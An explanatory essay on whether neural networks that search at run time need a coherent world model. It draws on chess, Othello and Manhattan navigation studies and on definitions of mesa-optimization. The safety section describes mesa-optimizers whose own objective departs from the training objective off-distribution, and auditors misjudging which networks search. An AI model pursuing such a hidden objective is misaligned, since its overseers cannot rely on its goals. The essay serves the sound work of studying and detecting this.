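# Does learned runtime search need a coherent world model, and is such a model enough?

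## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which training tunes until the outputs score well on some task. A network performs runtime search if, once in use, it forms several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them, and uses the evaluations to choose among them. The alternative is an amortised policy, a trained mapping from situation to action that does not compare candidates when it runs. The term "amortised" is borrowed from accounting and is used here because the work of finding out what tends to be good was already done during training.

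Look-ahead and rules of thumb can look identical from the outside. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a hand-written search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without that search. The network alone, which picks its move in a single pass from input to output, still rates over 2600 on the website Lichess. It might look ahead, as human players do, or it might combine many rules of thumb about the current position, for instance that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually worth having. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in hard tactical positions but did not claim that the network looks ahead everywhere.

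Navigation is a more awkward case. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. When tested on intersection pairs absent from its training data, the model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest path 97% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from the models' directions included streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers passing over other streets. When they replaced roughly one turn in ten with the legal turn that the shortest-route model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%.

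Vafa and colleagues measured the network's implied map but did not examine how the network picks each turn. Their result supports the claim that the map is badly inaccurate, but it doesn't show that the network is recalling trained responses rather than searching. That conclusion also requires the premise that a network can't search without an accurate internal model of the world, because it has to work out what each action would lead to. Their result doesn't test this premise. An accurate map wouldn't show that a network searches either, since a network with a flawless map of Manhattan might still choose its turns by recall.

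### A map with five streets

A toy street map illustrates the terms. It has six intersections (S, A, B, C, D and G) and five one-way streets: S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D and D→G. A driver starts at S and wants to reach G. No street leaves C, so C is a dead end.

In planning theory, a state is one distinct situation of the world, here the intersection where the car stands. LaValle (2020), in the *Problem Formulation* section of his planning textbook, advises leaving irrelevant facts out of the state, such as the condition of light bulbs in China when a robot is navigating France. An action is something the planner can do in a state, here taking one of the streets that leave the intersection. The transition function, written x′ = f(x, u), gives the state x′ that results from applying action u in state x. The goal is the state or set of states that the planner is trying to reach.

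When an action's outcome is uncertain, the transition function gives probabilities for the possible next states. A transition model is a planner's or network's copy of this function, accurate or not. "World model" often means the same thing, though Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists learned simulators and video generators among the things people call by that name. The narrow sense, in which a world model is a transition model, is the useful one for the question about search. A record of the present state alone ("the car is at B") is a state representation, which contains no information about where any street goes.

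A policy maps the available information to an action, or to a probability for each action. "At S drive to B, at B drive to D, at D drive to G" is a complete policy for this trip, and a car could follow it without a map. The value of a state measures how well things should go from there onward. If driving each street subtracts one point, D has a value of −1, B of −2 and S of −3, while A and C have no finite value because the goal can't be reached from either. One output of the Leela network, the policy head, gives a probability for each legal move, and another, the value head, predicts the result of the game.

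Forward search starts at S and keeps a list of intersections to examine. LaValle's *General Forward Search* gives a template with many variants, and the simplest always examines the intersection that has been on the list longest. On the map, it first removes S and adds A and B, which S's streets lead to. Removing A adds C, and removing B adds D. C has no way out, so removing it adds nothing. Removing D adds G, and the search succeeds when G reaches the front of the list. If the search also records which intersection led to each new one, it can trace the route back from G through D and B to S, which gives S-B-D-G. If the list had emptied first, the search would have reported failure.

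Backward search starts at G and looks for streets that lead into it. The only one is D→G. Only B→D leads into D, and only S→B leads into B, so the search reaches S and finds the same route without examining A or C. As LaValle points out, this is the same as reversing every street and searching forward from the goal, and it can save work when many actions branch out from the start.

### Three faulty copies

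Now leave the real streets alone and give the search a faulty copy of the map.

Suppose the copy omits A→C. Forward search examines A, finds no street there, moves on to B and returns S-B-D-G as before. Backward search never examines A, so the omission doesn't change its result on this trip either.

Suppose instead that the copy omits B→D. Forward search goes through S, A, B and C, empties the list, and reports that no route exists. Backward search reaches D and stops because nothing in the copy leads into D. The car stays at S even though the real route still exists.

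The most harmful copy keeps all five true streets and adds a false sixth, A→G. Forward search now returns S-A-G, which reaches G in two streets instead of three. The driver arrives at A and finds that the only real street from there goes to C, from which there is no way back.

In all of these cases, the same search procedure formed candidate routes, checked them against the goal and returned what it found. Only the map differed, and the quality of the answer changed with it.

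### Necessary, coherent, sufficient

The argument about the taxi network combines several claims that the map helps to separate, and they depend on two terms from logic, "necessary" and "sufficient". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) explains them using an elephant. If all elephants have trunks, being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. An animal without a trunk can't be an elephant, but an animal with one could be a tapir. A copy of the map that omits B→D can never yield the true route to G, so that street is necessary for a correct answer, while A→C is not. Including all the true streets is not sufficient, because the copy with the invented A→G includes them all and still gives a wrong answer.

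Is a transition model necessary for search? With no streets in its copy, the forward procedure takes S off the list and halts, which suggests that it needs something to compute with. But a model could be necessary for searching at all or for searching well, and the argument about the taxi network shifts between these two claims. When the copy lacks B→D, the procedure still searches, even though the search fails.

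A separate question is whether the model must be coherent, meaning roughly that it treats all histories leading to the same state alike and distinguishes histories leading to different states. A driver who reaches the same corner by two different routes faces the same streets, and a coherent model has to reflect that. The Manhattan transformers often did not. Search could need a model without needing a coherent one. The toy map offers some support for this, because the copy without A→C still works for planning the trip to G. But the toy example separates the map from the search procedure by design, and a trained network might not.

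The sufficiency question is whether a system that has a good model will also search. A system can have a perfect model and not use it, like a driver who follows a memorised list of three turns and leaves the map in the glove compartment. Even a planner built to search can fail with a perfect model. *IMWM* (2026) describes an experiment on a planner that tries out action sequences in a learned model. The researchers replaced the model's predictions with the environment's true dynamics, without changing the number of sequences the planner could try. The planner could still miss the goal, because none of the sequences it proposed led there.

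These distinctions determine what an observer can infer. If search requires a transition model, then proof that a network lacks one rules out search, and proof of search is a reason to expect a model. Finding a model does not by itself show whether the network searches. Finding a patchy model rules out search only if search also requires the model to be coherent, which does not follow from the claim that search requires a model.

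### Looking inside a network

Behaviour is weak evidence either way of whether a system searches at runtime. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in very reliably but runs no algorithm; its designer did the searching. A system can also fail when its look-ahead is working normally. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of chess puzzles in which this happened to the Leela network: its middle layers found the winning move, but later layers replaced it with a safer, worse one. When the researchers pushed the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

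Researchers therefore examine the activations directly. One of their main tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from the activations. To test whether a driving network represents its location, researchers could record its activations on many trips, label each recording with the true intersection, and train a probe to predict the label. High accuracy on new trips means the information is present. If accuracy is low, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

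A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves this with a tiny network that takes three numbers and outputs their sum. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the sum of all three, and another holds the third number alone. The output depends only on the unit that holds the full sum. A probe can therefore read the sum of the first two numbers correctly every time from a unit that has no effect on the output.

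Probing for the present state leaves a further gap for the question about search, because it tests the state representation but not the transition model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows this in a simulation where a controller must swing a pole upright on a moving cart. The planner used the true simulator as its model, with noise added to the predicted transitions. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell. On the same toy map, a network could represent "the car is at A" without error and also represent the false street A→G.

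A causal intervention tests whether a network uses the information a probe finds in it. The researcher changes an activation or a weight and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates a common form, activation patching, with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher reruns the Colosseum sentence but replaces the activation at one point in the network with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two sentences.

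Jenner and colleagues used both tools on Leela. Their probe identified the best move two turns ahead (the player's own next move after the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy in positions where the network finds a single best line. Because this alone would show only that the information is present, they also altered a piece on the board, saved the resulting activations, and patched them into the run on the original position, one square at a time. In one of the later layers, patching the square where that later move would land cut the log-odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious reason to matter, the most influential one in each puzzle cut the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. The future move therefore influenced the choice of the present one. This does not show that Leela compares alternatives, though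 Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it considers more than one line of play.

Interventions are also limited, because they can show that an activation matters without showing what it represents. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in networks trained to count objects in images, patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the answer even though probes could recover little about the count from the same place. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sensibly recommends probing to form a hypothesis, then intervening to test it.

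This matters for safety because a trained system may itself run an optimization process toward an objective of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimization. That objective may agree with the training objective on the training data and differ from it elsewhere. In their example, an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may head for red things in mazes where the doors are blue. If an auditor looks for such systems by treating a complete and accurate map as the mark of search, she will clear a network that searches over the copy without A→C, although it plans the trip to G as well as any other. She will also wrongly report search in a network that stores all five streets but drives from a memorised list of three turns.

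## What counts as searching at run time

Most discussions of mesa-optimization start from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar) for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer found by another optimizer, such as a training process. The programmers choose the training criterion, which the paper calls the base objective, but nobody directly chooses the mesa-objective, the criterion that the trained system uses in its own search.

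This definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, regardless of what the system achieves. An observer could infer, for any object, an objective that its behaviour happens to maximise, which Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective. Even a brick has one, since it perfectly meets the objective of behaving as it does, but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective.

The definition covers both planners, which search through plans, and training algorithms, which search through possible weights. It does not mention consequences. Whether an optimizer needs a transition model depends on what it is searching for. A planner has to work out where a plan leads before it can score the plan, but a program that looks through a list of numbers for the one closest to 50 can score each number without predicting anything.

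Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define something narrower. For them a plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent is planning if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

Bush and colleagues needed a new definition because they were studying a model-free agent, one whose designers gave it no explicit world model. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, planning usually means consulting such a model, so a model-free agent could never count as planning, whatever it computed internally. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and accept predictions "regardless of the method used". They point out that other fields never required an explicit model. In classical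 AI, planning is a search for actions that lead to a goal state, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel define it as choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

Part of the dispute over world models is therefore about definitions. The usual reinforcement-learning definition of a planner includes having a world model, so no experiment could find a planner without one. Bush and colleagues' second condition requires a planner to have some way of predicting consequences, but leaves it to evidence whether that predictor must be complete, accurate or coherent. Hubinger and colleagues' definition leaves open even whether prediction is needed, at least for searches over things other than plans.

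### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which he thought covered only half of what people mean by optimization. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again, and only the final output matters. His example is simulated annealing, which improves a candidate solution through many trial changes. A control process gets one attempt, as when a heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its fins, and each adjustment changes which later ones are available. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection processes, and Demski says that leaving out control "isn't obviously right".

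One kind of process can contain the other. A chess program is a controller as far as the game is concerned, because it can't take its moves back, but it chooses each move by selection among many continuations. Demski's missile is the reverse case. It may use a simple world model to track its target and still steer by a fixed formula, in which case it has a model and an objective and does no search. (He adds that he isn't sure how actual missiles work.)

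John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, draws a related distinction between searching in a map and searching in the territory. *Searching for Search (old)*, a set of draft notes on learned search, quotes his examples of a route planner, which searches over things in a model, and a thermostat or water flowing downhill, which optimize over things in the world. On the five-street map, a driver at S can trace the street to A with a finger, find the dead end at C, and still choose another street, but a driver who tries it in the car gets stuck at C. The two distinctions mostly coincide. Natural selection is an exception because it compares many candidates, which makes it a form of selection, but it searches in the territory, since the candidates are real organisms.

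A network that must commit to a move before seeing the result can only compare moves using an internal model. We can grade it as a selector, by whether it picks the best option according to that model, or as a controller, by whether its choice turns out well in the world. The driver whose map includes the false street A→G is a perfect selector but fails as a controller, because the chosen route leaves the driver stranded.

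### Five hard cases

The verdicts on the lookup table and the image classifier come from Hubinger and colleagues, and the verdict on the thermostat comes from Demski. The other verdicts below follow from the wording of the definitions, some less clearly than others.

| Case | Internal search for high scorers | Planning by predicted consequences | Selection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of perfect moves | No | No | No | Yes |
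| Thermostat | No | No | No | Yes |
| Image classifier | No | No | No | No |
| Gradient descent on examples in the prompt | Yes, barely if it takes one step | No | Yes, barely if it takes one step | No |
| Activation spreading from the goal | Probably | Yes, if implicit plans count | Probably | Yes |

A lookup table that stores the right move for every position does not search, even though it plays perfectly, because it never has a second candidate move to compare with the first. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that learns the output for each input separately "will never be a mesa-optimizer". The table still counts as a controller, because it steers the game toward a win.

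A thermostat comes closer to search, since most thermostats represent a target. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes one that subtracts the current temperature from the desired one to get its next action, and classes this as goal-directed behaviour without search. The thermostat doesn't predict how warm the room would be with the heater on and with it off, then pick the better result.

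*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) raises the case of an image classifier because such a classifier starts from a huge range of possible images and, layer by layer, puts nearly all its probability on one label. Under a purely behavioural definition, such as Alex Flint's, an optimizing system moves predictably toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points. The classifier seems to meet this definition, although few people worried about mesa-optimization have classifiers in mind.

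The classifier also scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score. This differs from forming candidates, evaluating them and choosing by the result, though it looks similar, because the network produces each score directly as a trained response. It doesn't first take up "cat" as a candidate and then work out how good an answer "cat" would be. The same is true of Leela's policy head and of a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hubinger and colleagues seem to agree, because they suggest that a DQN agent good at chess would plausibly have to learn something like an internal tree search, and that this would make it a mesa-optimizer. If comparing the final estimates were enough, the agent would be a mesa-optimizer even without the tree search.

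Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a model must predict what goes with 3. A program could solve this by gradient descent. It would guess a slope w, measure the error as ½Σ(wx − y)², and move w against the gradient, Σ(wx − y)x. With a starting guess of 0 and a step size of 0.1, w goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) argues that trained transformers do something similar while they run. One step needs only a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified form of the operation a transformer uses to combine different parts of its input. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) applies Hubinger and colleagues' term "mesa-optimization" to this process.

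The term fits, since Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers and this is a learning algorithm that runs inside the network. It is not planning, because the candidates are slopes and there are no future actions with consequences to predict. The case for calling it search is weak when there is only a single step, because starting from 0, the new slope is just 0.1 × Σxy, a weighted sum that involves no comparison of alternatives. The single-step case also has the strongest proof. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the training data, the trained network carries out one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. It also proves that in general the trained network will not perform plain gradient descent on that problem. Where the first result holds, the network uses what it has fitted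 to predict the next item in the sequence. The optimization therefore produces the predictive model, and the network can optimize without already having one.

A network that **spreads activation from the goal** has one unit for each square of a grid, or for each intersection of the five-street map. The unit for the goal, G, holds the value 1, and the others start at 0. At every tick, each of the others takes 0.9 times the largest value among the units its streets lead to. After three ticks, D holds 0.9, B holds 0.81 and S holds about 0.73, while A and C remain at 0. The car at S compares A with B and drives to B because its value is higher.

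This is the hardest of the five cases to classify because the network never lists a route. But each value scores the best route onward from that intersection, and the connections between units encode where each street leads. If a trail of rising values counts as a plan, the network meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions. (The agent they studied, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, extends some of its plans backward from the targets and is the nearest documented case.) The network probably also meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, with the 1 at G as the represented objective. This is only a toy example, but moving the goal is a useful test. If the 1 moves to C, the same connections send the car to A. A network that had stored 0.81 for B and 0 for A during training would get the car to G just as well, but would keep sending it to B after the goal moved.

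### Why good play can't decide

No behavioural test limited to a finite set of situations can distinguish a system that searches from every system that only looks up answers. We could record what the searcher does in each situation and give the list to a lookup system, which would then behave identically across the whole set. If the searcher picks randomly among good moves, the list can hold probabilities. If its choice depends on what happened earlier, each entry can correspond to a whole history.

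The trip from S to G needs a list of only three entries, but a list for Sokoban would be far longer. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. With no walls and fixed targets, the boxes and the agent can be arranged in about 38 million ways. If the targets can be anywhere, the number rises to about 24 trillion, and different wall layouts multiply it further. A network with far too few weights to store such a list isn't using one.

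A system that plays a game well could be using rules instead of search. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so perfect play there is no evidence of search. They conjecture that chess is different under reasonable limits on computation.

How strongly good performance suggests that a network is searching depends on the task. *Searching for Search (old)* gives two extremes. On a hill with a single peak, a climber who always steps upward reaches the top and gains little from exploring other paths, so success there doesn't show whether a network searches. The other extreme is finding an input that produces a given cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed so that a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. A solver has to keep trying candidates, so a network that reliably cracked fresh hashes would almost certainly be searching. Mazes and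 most other tasks fall somewhere in between. Bush and colleagues' agent plays better when it gets extra time to compute, but some mechanism other than planning might explain the improvement, so they looked inside the agent.

### Fuzzy edges

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski calls search "an incredibly ambiguous concept" and describes a continuum. It starts with brute-force search, followed by search guided by heuristics. Next come methods such as binary search, which exploit the structure of a problem but still go through possibilities one after another. These are followed by methods that need no iteration, such as using calculus to find a maximum, then by decision trees, which compute a little, and lookup tables, which compute hardly anything. Demski proposes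 using "mesa-optimizer" for the whole continuum, because two systems that steer equally well toward a bad outcome are equally worrying.

That is a reasonable policy for someone trying to prevent harm, but it doesn't help answer whether search needs a world model. A lookup table contains no transition model, so if lookup tables count as searchers, then search doesn't need one, but this would show nothing about planners.

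NicholasKees and janus find that it is also unclear what counts as a candidate in a search. People rarely solve hard problems by listing complete solutions. A chess player may look for threats that any good plan has to deal with, and someone planning a long trip knows they will need a flight even when they have settled little else. A researcher who looks only for candidate moves in a network's activations could miss a search over threats.

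We can still compare degrees of search. Choosing one option out of 2^N takes N bits of optimization, and NicholasKees and janus suggest asking where the bits come from. Hubinger and colleagues use the same unit, one bit for each halving of the space, and observe that either the training process or the trained network can do the halving. Suppose three networks each pick one of 1,024 possible plans. The first evaluates all 1,024, so all 10 bits come from comparison at run time. The second has learned rules that propose four plans and evaluates only those, so 8 bits come from the rules and 2 from comparison. The third looks up the answer without comparing any plans. Knowing that the second network compares four plans matters more than whether we call it a searcher or a bundle of heuristics.

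These figures depend on choosing 1,024 as the starting point, though. If the second network works with threats instead of whole plans, its space of options is different, and its 2 bits may not be comparable with the first network's 10. Demski says the difficulty is worse for a pure controller, because it takes only one path and the observer has to decide what the alternatives were.

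## What counts as a world model, and what makes one coherent

Whether search needs a world model depends on what counts as one, and researchers differ widely on this. Zhu adopts a broad definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Even a representation of a car's current position would qualify.

Zhu also distinguishes the kinds of prediction a network might learn. A policy, π(a | h, g), predicts the action a from the history h and the task g. A transition model, p(s′ | s, a), which Zhu calls a forward dynamics model, predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. An inverse dynamics model predicts which action turned one state into another. Zhu points out that a network trained only to continue sequences could learn to make any of these predictions, so the training method alone doesn't reveal which it has learned.

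Some models are explicit, and others exist only in the sense that an observer can recover them. A planner that calls a simulator has an explicit model, because a researcher can point to the component, read its predictions and replace it. An observer can also infer a model from a network's outputs, much as someone could sketch a city after watching enough taxis, and the sketch may correspond to nothing stored inside the network. (Some theorems recover a transition model from an agent's choices in this way.)

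### The board inside an Othello network

Much of the evidence on learned world models comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. They trained a transformer on game transcripts that list only the squares played, so the network received neither the rules nor the board.

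A transcript of an Othello game doesn't show who owns each square, because any move can flip discs placed long before. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the game as a deterministic process that updates the board, together with a constraint on which moves are legal. A full transition model of Othello would have to include both.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that probed the network for the state of the board. Li and colleagues first trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20%, while small nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7% in the deeper layers. Later researchers labeled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move,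 and linear probes then exceeded 99% accuracy from the middle layers onward. When these researchers altered the activations along the directions the probes had found, the network's predicted moves changed. The network therefore represents the current board and uses that representation to predict moves.

A planner needs more than that, because it has to work out the board that would follow each move it considers. The Othello network contains some of the update rule, since it couldn't recover the present board without working out the effects of past moves. Probes can read which discs the latest move flipped. An outside program could use the network as a transition model by adding a hypothetical move to the transcript, running the network again and reading the new board with a probe. But none of this shows that the network, while choosing a move, computes the boards its candidate moves would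 produce.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for representations of the rules as well as the board. They compared legal moves with three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that would have been legal for the other side. Linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and the kinds of violation from one another. They also tried to detect violations without labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next and comparing this with the usual shift at the same stage of legal games. This score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The figure rose to about 75% when they used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few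 learned features.

This is closer to a transition model, because legal moves are the transitions the game allows. It is still only part of one, because labeling a move as legal doesn't specify the board that follows. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, so it is unclear whether the network uses the information their probes decode.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the tests to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report accuracies of up to 99% and high similarity between the board features that the different models learned. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis. The results are good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one architecture, but the models again recovered the layout of the board.

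### Many small rules

Singh and colleagues build on earlier work which argued that the Othello network computes the board from a list of moves by applying many separate rules, each confined to a small part of the board. They describe one neuron (a single unit in a layer) that follows such a rule. If the last move was A4, and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

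The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 may well have trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. But it doesn't check who owned B4 and C4. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, nothing in that row changes colour, and the rule may mark C4 wrongly. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

To find more such neurons, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, here about the board and the latest move, whose answers predict the neuron's activity. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the network's eight layers, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity.

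To test whether these neurons matter, they picked a pattern of discs for each square that makes a move there legal, then switched off the neurons tied to that pattern. On the 48 squares outside the central block, the probability of the move fell by 0.062 on average when that pattern was present (the targeted cases) and by 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal (the comparison cases). The probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the comparison cases. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, which suggests that other mechanisms support it. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate from other research, a set of circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move and don't work by such rules.

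I think some readers go too far when they take these findings as evidence against a world model. They do so because the network seems to have many rules of thumb instead of the short procedure in an Othello rulebook.

Othello games last up to 60 moves, and the obvious program would apply the flips one move at a time. A transformer with eight layers can't do 60 dependent steps in a single pass, so it has to take shortcuts and run many checks at once. A conventional program for finding legal moves would also look like a loose collection of local checks if an engineer rewrote it to run in parallel. Whether the rules form one consistent game is a separate question, which has to be tested by looking at what the network does.

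### A world as a finite automaton

Vafa and colleagues devised such a test for any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. An automaton has finite sets of states and symbols, a starting state, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. An illegal symbol leads to a reject state with no way out. Othello fits this description, with moves as symbols, and so does driving through a city, with turns as symbols.

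A small game shows how the test works. Two players drop discs into two columns that hold three discs each, until the board is full. Each move is recorded as a symbol, 1 or 2, for the column chosen, and the state is the number of discs in each column. The histories 1-2 and 2-1 both lead to the state (1,1), while 1-1 leads to (2,0).

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, states that any two states of a minimal automaton (one with no redundant states) differ in the continuations they allow. The difference may not appear in the next move. From both (1,1) and (2,0), the next player can choose either column, but the continuation 1-1 is legal from (1,1) and illegal from (2,0), where the first disc fills the column. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, and this gives coherence a precise meaning.

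By Vafa and colleagues' definition, a network recovers the automaton if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to all the legal continuations and to no others. They prove that this is equivalent to identifying the legal next symbols perfectly after every legal history. Earlier researchers had checked how often a network's most probable next move was legal, but a network can score almost perfectly on that check and still be far from recovering the automaton.

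Vafa and colleagues use the example of cumulative Connect-4, a game with seven columns and n rows. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet it can only go wrong when some column is full. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold 0 to 1,000 discs, and only one of those 1,001 counts makes it full. The share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, so the model predicts a legal move on more than 99% of boards. Checking a few moves ahead may not help much either. Vafa and colleagues show two boards that share about 8.8 × 10²⁷ legal sequences of 29 moves.

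### Compression and distinction

Two tests replace the next-move check. One, the compression test, uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as 1-2 and 2-1. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. It accepts a continuation if it gives each symbol in it more than some minimum probability.

The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and uses the Myhill-Nerode boundary between those states. This boundary is the set of sequences that are legal from one state and become illegal from the other only at their last symbol. For (1,1) against (2,0), it contains six sequences: 1-1, 1-2-1, 2-1-1, 1-2-2-1, 2-1-2-1 and 2-2-1-1. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after a history leading to (1,1) and rejects after one leading to (2,0). Precision is the share of the model's own boundary sequences that actually separate the two states.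 A model that separates the states only on 1-1, and draws no false distinctions, has a recall of 1/6 and a precision of 1.

Each test can miss errors that the other detects. The model that gives every column the same probability passes the compression test perfectly, because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is 0. A model of the tiny game that wrongly treats the columns as two discs high also passes the compression test, because it is consistent with its own mistaken rules. But on the pair (1,1) and (2,0), its precision and recall are both 0, because it draws the wrong distinctions.

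A map can pass the compression test and still be inaccurate or incomplete. The copy of the five-street map with the false street A→G covers every intersection but is wrong at one of them. The copy without A→C is right about every street it contains, but it shows A as a dead end like C, so it doesn't distinguish the two. Both copies pass the test because a fixed map shows the same streets at an intersection however the car got there. If a network fails the test, no single map of this kind governs its output.

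### The Manhattan networks

The true street map in the taxi experiment has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each state pairs a current intersection with a destination, so there are almost 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of route: the shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi trips, shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. The table gives the networks' scores, where 1.00 is perfect.

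| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path network found the true shortest path on 97% of its test trips and almost always gave a legal next turn, and a probe could usually read the current location from it. Yet it passed the compression test, which requires treating two histories that lead to the same state alike, only about a tenth of the time. The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but still failed the compression test for half of the states. It scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, so its inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations.

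The compression test is strict. The researchers generated 30 continuations after one history and checked whether every turn in them had a probability above 1% after the other history. A single turn below the threshold counted as a failure, so the network could fail because of a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other.

The shortest-path network's low recall is also partly due to its training data rather than to an incoherent world model. The true boundary includes many legal but pointless routes, and a network trained only on shortest paths can be expected to give them almost no probability, because its training never separated illegal turns from merely bad ones. The training data doesn't explain a low compression score, though. The shortest way to a destination depends on where the car is and not on how it got there, so an ideal route-finder would pass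 the compression test even if it gave detours no probability.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the random-walk network has the right map and just makes occasional errors. They took routes from the true map and added random errors at the network's error rate. The map they reconstructed from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one they reconstructed from the network's own routes, so occasional errors alone don't explain the network's faulty map.

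They then forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones. A random detour uses any legal turn, and an adversarial detour uses the legal turn that the network ranks lowest. The next table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid at each replacement rate.

| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
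| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

Detours caused the two networks trained on shortest paths to fail, but the random-walk network coped well even when the researchers replaced half of its turns. It did so despite failing the compression test for half of the states, so a network can evidently be quite incoherent by this measure and still find its way after a detour. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, a news article about the work, incorrectly states that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

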